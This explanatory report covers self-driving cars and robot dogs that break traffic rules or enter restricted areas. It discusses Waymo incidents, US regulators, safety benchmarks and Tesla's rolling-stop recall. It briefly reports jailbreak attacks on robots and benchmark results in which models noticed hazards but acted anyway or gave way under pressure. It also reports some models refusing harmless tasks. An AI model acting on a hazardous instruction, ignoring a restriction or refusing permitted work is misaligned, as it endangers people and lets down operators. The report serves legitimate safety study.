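# Robots in restricted areas and self-driving cars that ignore traffic rules

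## How a machine comes to break a rule

Embodied AI is software that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves a physical machine such as a car or a robot. These machines sometimes enter restricted areas or break traffic rules. Some failures happen during normal operation. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi drove past a school bus that was loading children in Austin, Texas, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). People cause other failures deliberately. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, cite research on jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a language model drops its safety limits, and report that commercially available four-legged robots and driving assistants share this weakness.

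When researchers provoke a failure, they show that the machine can be made to fail. Because they chose the input, they have a good idea what caused the failure, and they can usually repeat it. But the test does not show how often the machine would fail in ordinary use. An attack may work nine times out of ten when people are trying to make it work, but on most days, most robots encounter no one who is trying to make them fail.

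A failure in service shows that the machine went wrong without anyone trying to make it fail. Investigators can also compare the failure with exposure, meaning the miles, trips or encounters in which the same thing could have happened. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects, reasoned this way in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It had one media report about a bus in Atlanta. Based on its contacts with Waymo and the roughly two million miles the company's cars were covering each week, it judged that similar earlier incidents were likely. Such evidence is weak on what caused the failure. Nobody controlled the conditions, somebody had to notice the event, and the manufacturer usually holds the logs.

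*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from an automotive engineering congress, counts driverless cars, warehouse robots, inspection drones and adaptive factory arms as embodied AI. Perlo and colleagues admit that the term is partly marketing, a way to set recent products apart from older robots. Li and colleagues do identify a real difference, though, between automation, which follows a set sequence in a structured environment, and autonomy, where the machine picks an action to suit the situation. A hospital cart on a rail cannot enter a closed ward unless somebody lays the rail there, but a cart that picks its own route has to recognise every time that the ward is closed. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of embodied AI safety, traces how faults and attacks spread between the layers of such a system and end in physical harm.

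### From sensor to steering wheel

A self-driving car might approach a junction where a road crew put out a temporary stop sign an hour earlier, while a cyclist comes from the right. In a talk that AI Engineer (2025) summarises, a Waymo researcher divided the car's job into perceiving the present scene, predicting how it will change, and planning turns, speed and steering. Sensors come before these three steps and brakes come after them.

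Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and gives the exact shape of objects. Radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Cameras read signs and tell a red light from a green one, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Most traffic restrictions consist of colour or lettering, so the cameras matter most for detecting them. Lidar detects a stop sign as little more than a flat plate on a pole. The cars also carry a detailed map, but it can't show signs put up after it was made. Waymo gives a temporary stop sign as an example of what the onboard computer has to detect live.

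Next the software turns the data into labelled objects, such as cyclists, kerbs and stop signs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which a fast model fuses the sensor streams, while a slower vision-language model, trained on pictures and text, interprets rare and confusing scenes. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane may be physically clear, so a car that looked only for free space would drive on. Many restrictions, such as a painted line or a strip of tape, don't physically block a car either.

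The software then forecasts what everyone else will do, for instance that the cyclist will reach the junction in three seconds. A wrong forecast can make a machine break a rule that it had interpreted correctly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, traces some of the company's school-bus failures to a change in its prediction software. After the change, cars that were yielding to a bus wrongly calculated that they were in the way and moved off.

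The planner, the part of the software that chooses the next movement, compares possible paths and weighs progress against safety, the law and the predicted behaviour of others. Li and colleagues report that their panel thought it would be a mistake to forbid the planner every illegal path, because safe driving sometimes requires breaking a rule, such as crossing a double yellow line to get round a hazard. They would have regulators ask for an openly stated ranking of priorities instead. That seems right, but a planner that can overrule a traffic rule could also do so for a bad reason.

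Waymo runs a separate check, which it calls "a hard backstop", to test each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The check evidently doesn't catch every error. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026 and again that November. Once a path passes the check, the control system converts it into braking and steering. The car slows for the sign, and the cycle starts again with fresh data.

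Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems that combine these stages in one neural network, which turns raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Li and colleagues say these systems use computing power more efficiently but are harder to interpret and need more testing after development. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with Waymo's head start.

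If the system has separate stages, an engineer investigating an incident can check whether the stop sign was on the list of objects. A single network may produce no such list, so even someone with the complete logs may be unable to tell whether the car detected the sign.

### Who is driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that US agencies use, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Nearly all the public debate about cars and traffic rules concerns Levels 2 and 4.

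In Level 2 driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 system despite its name. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) states that the driver remains fully responsible at all times, including for obeying traffic law. So when a Level 2 car runs a red light, the agency has to look at both what the software did and whether it did so too abruptly for an attentive driver to step in.

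At Level 4, or driverless operation, the system does all the driving and must bring the car to a safe stop if something fails, so nobody has to be ready to take over. Waymo's taxis work this way. US regulators call the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task an automated driving system. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' guide to its rules, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, applies the term from Level 3 upwards.

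A Level 4 system drives only on the roads, at the speeds, and in the weather and areas its makers designed it for, which engineers call its "operational design domain". Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of one feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. It also explains, as news reports often don't, that the levels describe features rather than vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. A higher level is not necessarily better, since a Level 4 taxi confined to one sunny district may handle fewer roads than a Level 2 system that works across a country with somebody watching it.

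Driverless cars still get help from people through remote assistance, in which a human elsewhere gives the car information or advice without steering it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's assistants answer specific requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and that the driving system may use or reject the answer. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

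How much the cars rely on remote assistants is unknown, because all seven companies covered in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can not only advise a car but also take it over and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. All the companies said that their cars would disregard dangerous advice. The Austin incident is evidence against this, since the car had stopped for the bus but drove on after an assistant wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals.

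### Five questions to ask of any incident

Saying that a car "ignored" a stop sign means that it moved as if the sign were not there. The word doesn't imply intention or identify the cause. Five questions, each illustrated here with an invented example, narrow down the cause.

1. Did the machine detect the restriction? A delivery robot rolls onto wet concrete because its camera did not pick out grey tape against a grey wall.
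2. Did it treat the restriction as binding? A car's software identifies a row of traffic cones correctly, but handles them as objects to steer around and not as the edge of a closed lane.
3. Did another goal outweigh it? A hospital cart registers a no-entry sign, but its planner puts a higher cost on late delivery than on passing the sign.
4. Did a human contribute? A car stops at a barrier and sends a query, and a remote assistant looking at a dark picture replies that the road is open.
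5. Did someone deliberately provoke the failure? A tester holds a forged entry permit up to a security robot's camera until the robot drives through a gate that its instructions put off limits.

One incident can have several of these causes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the freeway failures of spring 2026 both to not recognising construction zones and to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards. Mistaken advice from a human also does not rule out a software fault, because the software may have had enough information to reject the advice.

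The cause matters because different failures need different repairs. A car that fails to detect cones needs better sensing or more training examples. If it detects them and drives through anyway, more examples will help little, and engineers have to change how the planner responds to cones. Video from the street rarely shows which failure occurred, because the car drives through the cones in both cases, so much of what the public knows about causes comes from the companies' own filings.

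### Who investigates, and who can stop the cars

Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates possible defects afterwards, a spokesperson explained in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The agency does not approve new vehicle technology in advance. Federal law also requires manufacturers to notify NHTSA of any safety defect that poses an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.

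Complaints, crash reports or press coverage can start an inquiry, and no set number of complaints triggers one. Most inquiries begin as a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA sends the manufacturer questions and gauges how widespread and dangerous the problem is. An NHTSA presentation lists the possible outcomes as a recall, closure of the case, or an upgrade to an engineering analysis, which is a detailed technical study. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency aims to complete a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18. The public can also petition for an investigation, and the agency tries to decide on a petition within four months.

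A recall is a formal declaration that a product has a safety defect, and it comes with a free remedy. According to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, the manufacturer can start one itself or NHTSA can order it. The term is misleading for software, because the vehicles don't have to go anywhere. Waymo filed its school-bus recall on 10 December 2025, about three weeks after it finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles. NHTSA's preliminary evaluation was then less than two months old, so a recall doesn't have to wait for an engineering analysis.

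If failures continue after the repair, the agency can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate and, in some cases, whether the recall covered enough vehicles. NHTSA opened one on Waymo and school buses on 6 November 2026, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair.

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that determines the probable cause of accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them, but it cannot enforce its recommendations. The FAA, the federal aviation regulator, receives such recommendations and says a recipient does not have to carry them out, but must reply formally and give reasons for what it will or will not do.

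States grant permission to run driverless cars. In California, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service, and each test phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars. The rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also create a notice of noncompliance, which police can issue to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a moving violation. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, or where, how fast or in what weather its cars may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates robotaxi companies, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) by the law firm Covington.

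Texas has required a state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles since 28 May 2026. Its motor vehicle department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization, but says it is unlikely to act unless the driving could result in serious bodily injury or death. Police handle lesser violations at the roadside. California did not wait for an injury before it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. The ban followed incidents in construction zones in which, Waymo told CBS News, nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

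## Robot dogs and restricted areas

A robot dog is a four-legged machine that can carry cameras up stairs and over clutter that would stop most wheeled robots. Boston Dynamics' Spot can walk round an industrial facility and visit its thermometers, pressure gauges and chemical sight glasses, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Such facilities often have rooms where the robot shouldn't go. A person who steers the robot or programs its route in advance is responsible for keeping it out of those rooms, but when a language model chooses the route, keeping the robot out depends partly on the model.

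### From instruction to footstep

In *Quadrupped-Legged Robot Movement Plan Generation using Large Language Model*, Muhtadin, Putu A. B. M. and colleagues (2025) gave instructions in ordinary language to a Jueying Lite 3, a robot dog made by DeepRobotics. A language model turned each instruction into a plan, and software turned the plan into navigation commands. The model ran on a separate server because the robot's onboard computer could not handle it. The robot tracked its position with lidar, motion sensors and a running estimate of how far it had walked. It succeeded in over 90% of trials across four indoor scenarios, which ranged from jobs in a single room to trips between zones.

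*Skill-Nav* (2025) describes a common way of dividing the work of moving a robot dog. A planner, possibly a language model, picks waypoints, the points that the robot should reach next. A separate controller, trained in simulation, then moves the legs to reach each one without hitting anything. The controller receives only positions, so it treats a waypoint inside a forbidden room like any other.

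Commercial products now work in a similar way. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can register a robot's navigation software as a "tool", a function that Google's model can call by name. In the demonstration, the model calls Spot's navigation and arm functions to fetch a snack. The developer's choice of tools already restricts the model, since it can't open a door without a tool for doing so.

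### Three ways to close a room

Suppose a night manager types "patrol the warehouse but stay out of the server room". The model might break this into steps: walk to the loading bay, take a picture, go down each aisle, and return to the charging dock. Each step becomes a call to the navigation software, which computes a path and sends waypoints to the leg controller.

If the restriction exists only in the instruction, the model has to identify the server room and leave it off the list. It also has to follow the restriction an hour later, when a blocked aisle forces a new plan. Even if the list is correct, navigation software that has no record of the restriction may send the dog through the server room if that is the shortest path between two aisles.

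The manager could instead mark the server room as a no-go zone on the robot's map. The navigation software then rejects any path that crosses the zone, whatever destination the model sets. This safeguard fails if the map is out of date, if the robot's position estimate is wrong, or if the model has a tool that edits the map.

Engineers can enforce such a zone with a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast a machine may approach a boundary. Let *h* be the distance in metres from the robot to the edge of the zone. A filter between the planner and the legs passes only commands that satisfy

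d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. With α at 0.5 per second, the dog may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, at 0.1 metres per second from 20 centimetres, and not at all at the edge. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) applies the general idea to legged robots: language produces the intermediate goals, and the system has to respect its safety constraints along the whole route. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, point out that these methods cover only hazards that somebody can specify in advance as limits on the robot's state. A room with fixed walls qualifies. "Don't disturb anyone who is working" does not.

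A locked door can keep a robot out even if its model, map and position estimate are all wrong. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, argues for this kind of protection, including safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right" and a physical emergency brake. In an empty warehouse at night, nobody is there to press a button, so the brake would need an automatic trigger, such as a door sensor wired to the robot's stop circuit. Locks can also fail, for instance when a cleaner props the door open.

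Google does not present its models as a substitute for such barriers. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a feature that stops work when a person enters the robot's area but is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work. If an intrusion would do serious damage, site operators should therefore rely on the map and the lock and treat the typed instruction as a convenience.

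### When someone provokes the failure

In 2024, University of Pennsylvania researchers got a robot dog to enter restricted areas and a simulated car to ignore stop signs. Wojcik reports in the engineering school's announcement that the researchers' deliberate attacks had a 100% success rate on three systems. The result shows that people could misuse such systems, but not how often the systems fail in normal use.

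### Tests without an attacker

Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score different models, come closer to ordinary use. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), published on 24 November, is one of the newest. It has eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction is harmless but the scene contains a hazard. In one, an operator asks the robot to put whatever needs to stay cold in the fridge. The fridge is for reagents, and one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture, so the robot should decline and tell someone.

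Alt posed each job in six settings, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to closed-loop control of a simulated arm. In closed-loop control, the model receives the result of each command before issuing the next. Across six models, the share of runs with a hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, account for the rise. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. Among the closed models, Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in every setting, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never went above 10%.

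The two GPT models were also the most cautious on harmless jobs. Across the two closed-loop settings (text input and simulator), they left 20% and 28% of the hazard-free versions unfinished, though some of those failures came from the simulated robot. They often stopped to ask where to pour a harmless liquid. A patrol dog this cautious would stay out of the server room but might also stop at every unlabelled door, and a busy site would probably switch it off or loosen its instructions.

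When a model declined, a scripted operator insisted up to three times, without new information about the hazard. In closed-loop control this turned 22% of the refusals into hazardous actions, compared with 10% in chat, and most of the reversals followed the first mild reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in only 2 of 220 closed-loop runs but gave way under pressure in another 54. The GPT models never gave way. Supervisors insist like this every day, and it isn't an attack. In the warehouse, a restriction in the instruction may therefore last only until somebody tells the dog that going in is fine. Alt suggests rules about who may override a refusal and what the override must contain, such as an acknowledgement of the specific hazard.

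The study is small, with eleven tasks and one simulated arm, and it ran the models at low reasoning effort. Another AI model scored the chat answers, and one person checked only 50 of its verdicts.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a physical robot with two arms. The five instructions were dangerous in themselves, but most sounded mundane, such as putting a can on a burner when it held compressed air. Seven models refused 73% of the requests in text. On the robot, six of them refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they controlled the position of the grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its robot trials.

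All seven were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so this result seems to conflict with Alt's finding that closed models hold steady. The kind of control may explain part of the difference. Alt's models chose named skills such as "pick" and "pour", and in the laboratory tasks they could look up what a vessel contained. Sun and colleagues' models steered grippers from camera images and often misidentified what they were handling. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the models received a list of the objects. The models still never refused the burner task, the screwdriver in the toaster or the lithium power bank in water, all of which they mostly refused in text. The two studies also used different measures, as one counted hazardous actions and the other counted refusals. Sun and colleagues used only one wording per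 task and few trials per model, so their study is better evidence that refusal can collapse than of how often it does.

### Not noticing, or noticing and going ahead

Researchers disagree about why the models fail. *IS-Bench* (2025), which tests household robots in simulation, concludes that they fail mainly because they don't perceive the risks. Sun and colleagues likewise found that misidentification was the most common failure on their physical robot, with one model describing a baby doll as a bag of pink food. But Alt found that in 73% of unsafe runs, models had flagged the hazard before going ahead. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that mixing two liquids would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its final report, and then poured them together anyway.

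Much of the disagreement probably comes from the test design. Alt always included the clue to the hazard in the model's input, whereas a model working from a camera has to find the clue first. A clearer sign on the server-room door would help a dog that fails to identify the room, but not one that identifies it and goes in anyway to finish its patrol.

Better planning does not cure the second problem. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, built 12,279 tasks in a formal language that lets software check whether a plan reaches its goal and whether it triggers a danger. They scored each of 23 models on feasibility *F*, the share of plans that work, and on safety intention *SI*, the share that avoid danger whether or not they work. The share of tasks completed safely, *S*, came out close to the product of the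 two:

*S* ≈ *F* × *SI*

A model that scores 50% on both feasibility and safety intention completes about a quarter of its tasks safely. If its feasibility rises to 100% and its safety intention stays the same, it completes half of its tasks safely, but the other half of its plans now work and cause harm. The 18 open models showed a similar pattern. From the smallest to the largest, feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while safety intention stayed between 38% and 57%. The best planner overall, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one on about 28%.

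Those scores come from 1,044 tasks that the researchers chose for their difficulty, and the models date from November 2025. The kind of danger the models missed may be a more lasting finding. Breaches of privacy and social norms made up about 16% of the tasks on which every model in a panel of seven avoided the danger, and over 42% of those on which none did. In one example, a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that physical dangers, unlike norms, show up as changes a sensor can detect. An order to stay out of the server room is closer to a norm, because the robot dog does no physical damage by going in.

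Recognising a single hazardous action is also easier than avoiding hazards throughout a long task. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) first asked nine models whether single household actions were safe, then had them plan whole tasks, with an average of more than 20 steps, in homes with about a dozen hazards each. Qwen3-32B judged 92.6% of the single actions correctly, but at best about half of its plans were free of hazards. Gemini 3 Pro did best, completing 78.19% of the tasks safely after being prompted to review its own plan. The models were given complete written descriptions of each home, so errors in visual perception can't explain the gap.

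### Rules that have to last

The server-room ban is a standing rule that the robot has to follow while doing other tasks. In *SafeAgentBench*, Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this with 50 long simulated tasks, each with a safety requirement such as turning off a burner within two steps of lighting it. They tested nine agent designs, mostly on GPT-4. The best, which had a memory module, completed 70% of the long tasks safely. No design refused more than 10% of the 300 short tasks with explicit dangers. Several designs did little damage, but mainly because they planned badly, so their low harm rates are weak evidence that more competent successors would be safe.

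Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks address rules more directly. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first, which compared models' and humans' judgements of whether an instruction was desirable. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which included a test where the model's standing instructions set limits, such as a maximum weight the robot could lift, and the model had to point to objects in a picture that were within those limits. Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, then the three leading models, identified the likely injury in written scenarios about 92% of the time, so models that were good at recognising danger in general did not necessarily follow rules about the robot's physical limits. The test of limits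 used only 164 pictures, and newer models have since replaced all three.

A successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, objects that the benchmark does not address what a specific robot may do at a specific site. The objection is fair in the case of the server room. The room is dangerous to nobody, and the dog is barred from it only because the owner has decided so, which a model can't work out from general knowledge of safety.

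*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) includes path planning and compliance with safety rules among its categories. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), by Hundt and colleagues, tested for discrimination in tasks such as deciding how close to come to a person, which would matter for a robot dog that patrols corridors at night.

A second model can check the one controlling the robot. Zhu and colleagues measured harm rates from about 9% to 77% for six current models controlling robot arms. They counted near misses as harm, and 12 of their 92 simulated tasks contained planted malicious instructions, so the range doesn't reflect ordinary failures alone. They then added a smaller model that reviews the task, each action and each irreversible step before the robot carries it out. Harm rates fell for every model, and fell to zero for four of them on the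 physical robot, although that part of the test had only 13 tasks. Such a checker could stop a robot dog at the server-room door if the planning model failed to apply the rule against entering. But the checker is also a model judging from camera images, so it offers less assurance than a lock.

The physical and simulated robots in these three late-2026 studies were all arms. The results are relevant to the language model that would write a robot dog's plan, but much less so to how well the dog can determine its location or how its navigation software handles a bad destination.

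### The field record

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of a robot dog entering a restricted area without somebody steering it there or provoking it. The lack of reports is weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

One reason is remote operation. A person with a controller can walk a robot dog through any open door, and a bystander can't tell whether the person or the software chose the route. If the person chose it, the incident is an operator's error and isn't evidence about the software. If people steer most robot dogs most of the time, or send them on fixed inspection routes, the software has had few chances to choose a route into a restricted area. Nobody publishes how many hours robot dogs patrol on plans written by a language model.

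The other reason is that there is no public incident register for robot dogs. A robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus does so in front of parents and cameras, and NHTSA can demand the company's records. Delivery robots also make their mistakes in public, on pavements. A robot dog in a warehouse works on private property, where the only witnesses may be the owner's staff. If it enters the server room at night, staff may correct its map without telling anyone, or never notice. Jindal and colleagues cite the scarcity of accident reports on AI-driven machines as one reason to build benchmarks instead of waiting for real cases. To estimate how often robot dogs enter restricted areas, researchers would need operators to log the number of patrols, every unauthorised entry, and whether a person was steering at the time.

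## Teslas programmed to roll through stop signs

Robot dogs have no public incident register, but a carmaker that recalls vehicles in the United States must explain the defect to NHTSA in writing. In January 2022 Tesla filed such an explanation for a function it had deliberately written to let cars drive past stop signs without stopping. Some Teslas had been doing this for fifteen months.

Tesla called the function "rolling stop". It arrived on 20 October 2020 in a software release for a small group of customers who were trying out Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, the forerunner of today's FSD (Supervised). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the form that Tesla submitted, a car could pass through a junction at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if seven conditions held:

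1. The driver had switched the function on in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. The car had a clear enough view on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

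Suppose a Tesla with the function switched on approaches an all-way stop between two residential streets, both with 25 mph limits. It slows to 5 mph. A van is parked near the corner, nothing else is moving, and the software rates the view as good. All seven conditions hold, so the car rolls over the line and speeds up on the far side. If a cyclist is riding towards the junction in plain view, the fifth condition fails and the car stops completely, even though the other six still hold.

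### A choice, not an oversight

Before performing a rolling stop, Tesla's software had to detect the sign, establish that the junction was an all-way stop and check the speed limits. The car rolled through a sign it had recognised because Tesla had programmed it to do so. A car that misses a stop sign behaves differently. The Autopian describes a Tesla on FSD Beta that was still doing 35 mph about ten feet from an unobscured stop sign, a fifth of a second away, when its driver took over.

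In October 2021 Tesla introduced three driving profiles for drivers to choose from, "chill", "average" and "assertive", according to Streetsblog's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws* (2022). Some Tesla fans argued that the rolling stops in the bolder profiles probably applied only to optional stops, such as at the exit of a parking lot. Tesla's filing two weeks later showed they were wrong.

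Phil Koopman, who researches autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Streetsblog that the obligation to stop at a stop sign comes from state law. NHTSA can call a car's design unsafe because it breaks many state laws, but it can't enforce those laws. Streetsblog wrote that a recall over the assertive profile was unlikely any time soon. Tesla decided on one a week later, after meeting NHTSA on 10 and 19 January. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and a software update disabled the function.

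### Is rolling harmless when nobody is there?

Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the function. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. Claims Journal printed his defence alongside NHTSA's objection that federal law prohibits the sale of vehicles with unreasonably dangerous defects, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". The function allowed speeds of up to 5.6 mph, well above the 2 mph Musk cited. Tesla acknowledged in its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, that entering an all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of collision.

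The clean crash record is limited evidence of safety. Claims Journal reports that the number of US cars with FSD Beta grew from a few thousand at the end of September 2021 to nearly 60,000 in January 2022. For most of the time the function was available, only a few thousand cars could have used it, and some of their drivers may have left it off. There is no public count of how many stop signs the cars rolled through.

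Musk's defence also assumes that the sensors work, as does Waymo's later argument about school buses. If the cyclist at the residential junction were behind the parked van, the software would detect nobody, so the fifth condition would be met even though somebody was there. The sixth condition, a clear enough view, should catch some of these cases, but the software also judges the view. A full stop would give the cyclist a second or two to come out from behind the van. A car that skips the stop whenever its sensors show a clear road loses that protection when the sensors are wrong.

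Koopman made this objection to Streetsblog before the recall. He said that rolling through a stop sign presumes the car will detect every vulnerable road user, which it can't, because someone may pop out from behind a bush or the software may have a defect. Tesla was still calling the product a beta at the time.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the risk adds up. Let *p* be the chance that somebody is about to cross the car's path, *m* the chance that the software misses that person on the approach, and *r* the chance that it would still miss them after a full stop. The chance that the car drives on towards someone it has not detected is then

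*p* × *m* if it rolls, and *p* × *m* × *r* if it stops first.

If *p* is 1 in 20 and *m* is 1 in 1,000, a rolling car does this once in 20,000 crossings. If 50,000 cars each make two such crossings a day, it happens about five times a day. Most of these encounters would probably end harmlessly at low speeds. But if a supervising driver needs a second and a half to notice the cyclist and brake, a car moving at 5.6 mph will travel nearly four metres first.

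How much the stop helps depends on *r*. For a cyclist behind a van, *r* is low because she soon comes into view. If the software can't recognise someone, such as a person crouching to tie a shoelace, *r* is close to 1, and the stop helps mainly by giving the people involved more time to react.

Tesla can reply that its software reacts quickly when a judgement turns out wrong. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) describes dashcam footage of a car on FSD that had begun to cross a junction when another driver ran a stop sign. The Tesla braked hard and let the other car pass. Its owner said he had made the same wrong assumption and would have crashed. Tesla chose to publicise this clip, so it can't show how often the software avoids a crash this way. The clip also shows the software reacting to a car it had detected, and it can't react to the cyclist behind the van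 until it detects them.

### The case for driving like everyone else

People often roll through stop signs. According to InsideEVs, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said at a demonstration in August 2023 that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop, citing data that Tesla had analysed. Basenor's *FSD vs. Rolling Stops* (2026), a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, discusses a video of a police officer rolling through a stop sign and argues that regulators hold FSD to a standard that the police themselves don't meet. It adds that cars that drive more cautiously than surrounding traffic can confuse other drivers and disrupt busy junctions.

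The best safety argument along these lines would be that a driver who expects the car ahead to roll may run into it when it stops. That is plausible, but there is no known published count of rear-end crashes caused by Teslas stopping fully at stop signs, and Basenor gives no crash figures. The driver behind faces the same stop sign and should already be slowing down. The car ahead would have been moving at only 5 mph if it had rolled through, so most such collisions would probably be minor.

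Full stops could also tempt drivers to interfere. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Electrek offers a theory that some people rest a foot over the accelerator to hurry FSD through slow stops, and could then press it when they mean to brake. If the theory is right, it supports letting the car stop more briskly, but it hardly justifies skipping the stop.

Most people roll through stop signs, which shows that the police tolerate it but not that it is safe. Software also spreads a bad habit to every car that runs it, whereas a driver who overlooks cyclists behind vans is a danger only at the junctions he uses.

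### The second recall

Complaints continued after Tesla disabled the function. *Tesla Driver Says FSD Ran A Stop Sign* (Nedelea, 2022) describes a driver who blamed FSD when a police officer ticketed him in September 2022. This is one driver's account, and it doesn't show whether the software failed to detect the sign or detected it and rolled past.

In January 2023 NHTSA told Tesla it had concerns about FSD Beta in four situations and asked for a recall. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but decided on 7 February to recall the cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists 362,758 vehicles, covering every car with FSD Beta installed or pending installation. Three of the four situations were driving through junctions late in a yellow light, adjusting to changes in the speed limit, and going straight from a turn-only lane.

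The other situation involved stop signs. Tesla described the problem as the "perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at certain junctions, particularly empty ones. This seems to mean that the cars stopped too briefly, but it is unclear whether they always stopped completely. Tesla did not give a cause. It had found 18 warranty claims that might relate to the four situations, and it knew of no injuries or deaths.

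Tesla described the remedy just as vaguely, promising an update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers" in these situations. It did not specify a minimum time at the stop line or a test the new software had to pass. Anyone could have checked the 2022 repair, since a car either had the rolling-stop function or did not, but after the 2023 update an outsider could only watch cars at stop signs and guess what had changed.

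This kind of repair became harder to define with Tesla's next major version, FSD V12, which relied on a neural network that learned from video of human driving. Nearly all human drivers roll through stop signs. According to InsideEVs, Musk said at the August 2023 demonstration that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. On that drive, the car slowed at one sign, crossed the painted line and continued without stopping. Engineers can't delete a habit that a network has picked up from its training data the way they can delete a function they wrote. They have to train it out and then test whether it is gone.

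### Faster modes and current versions

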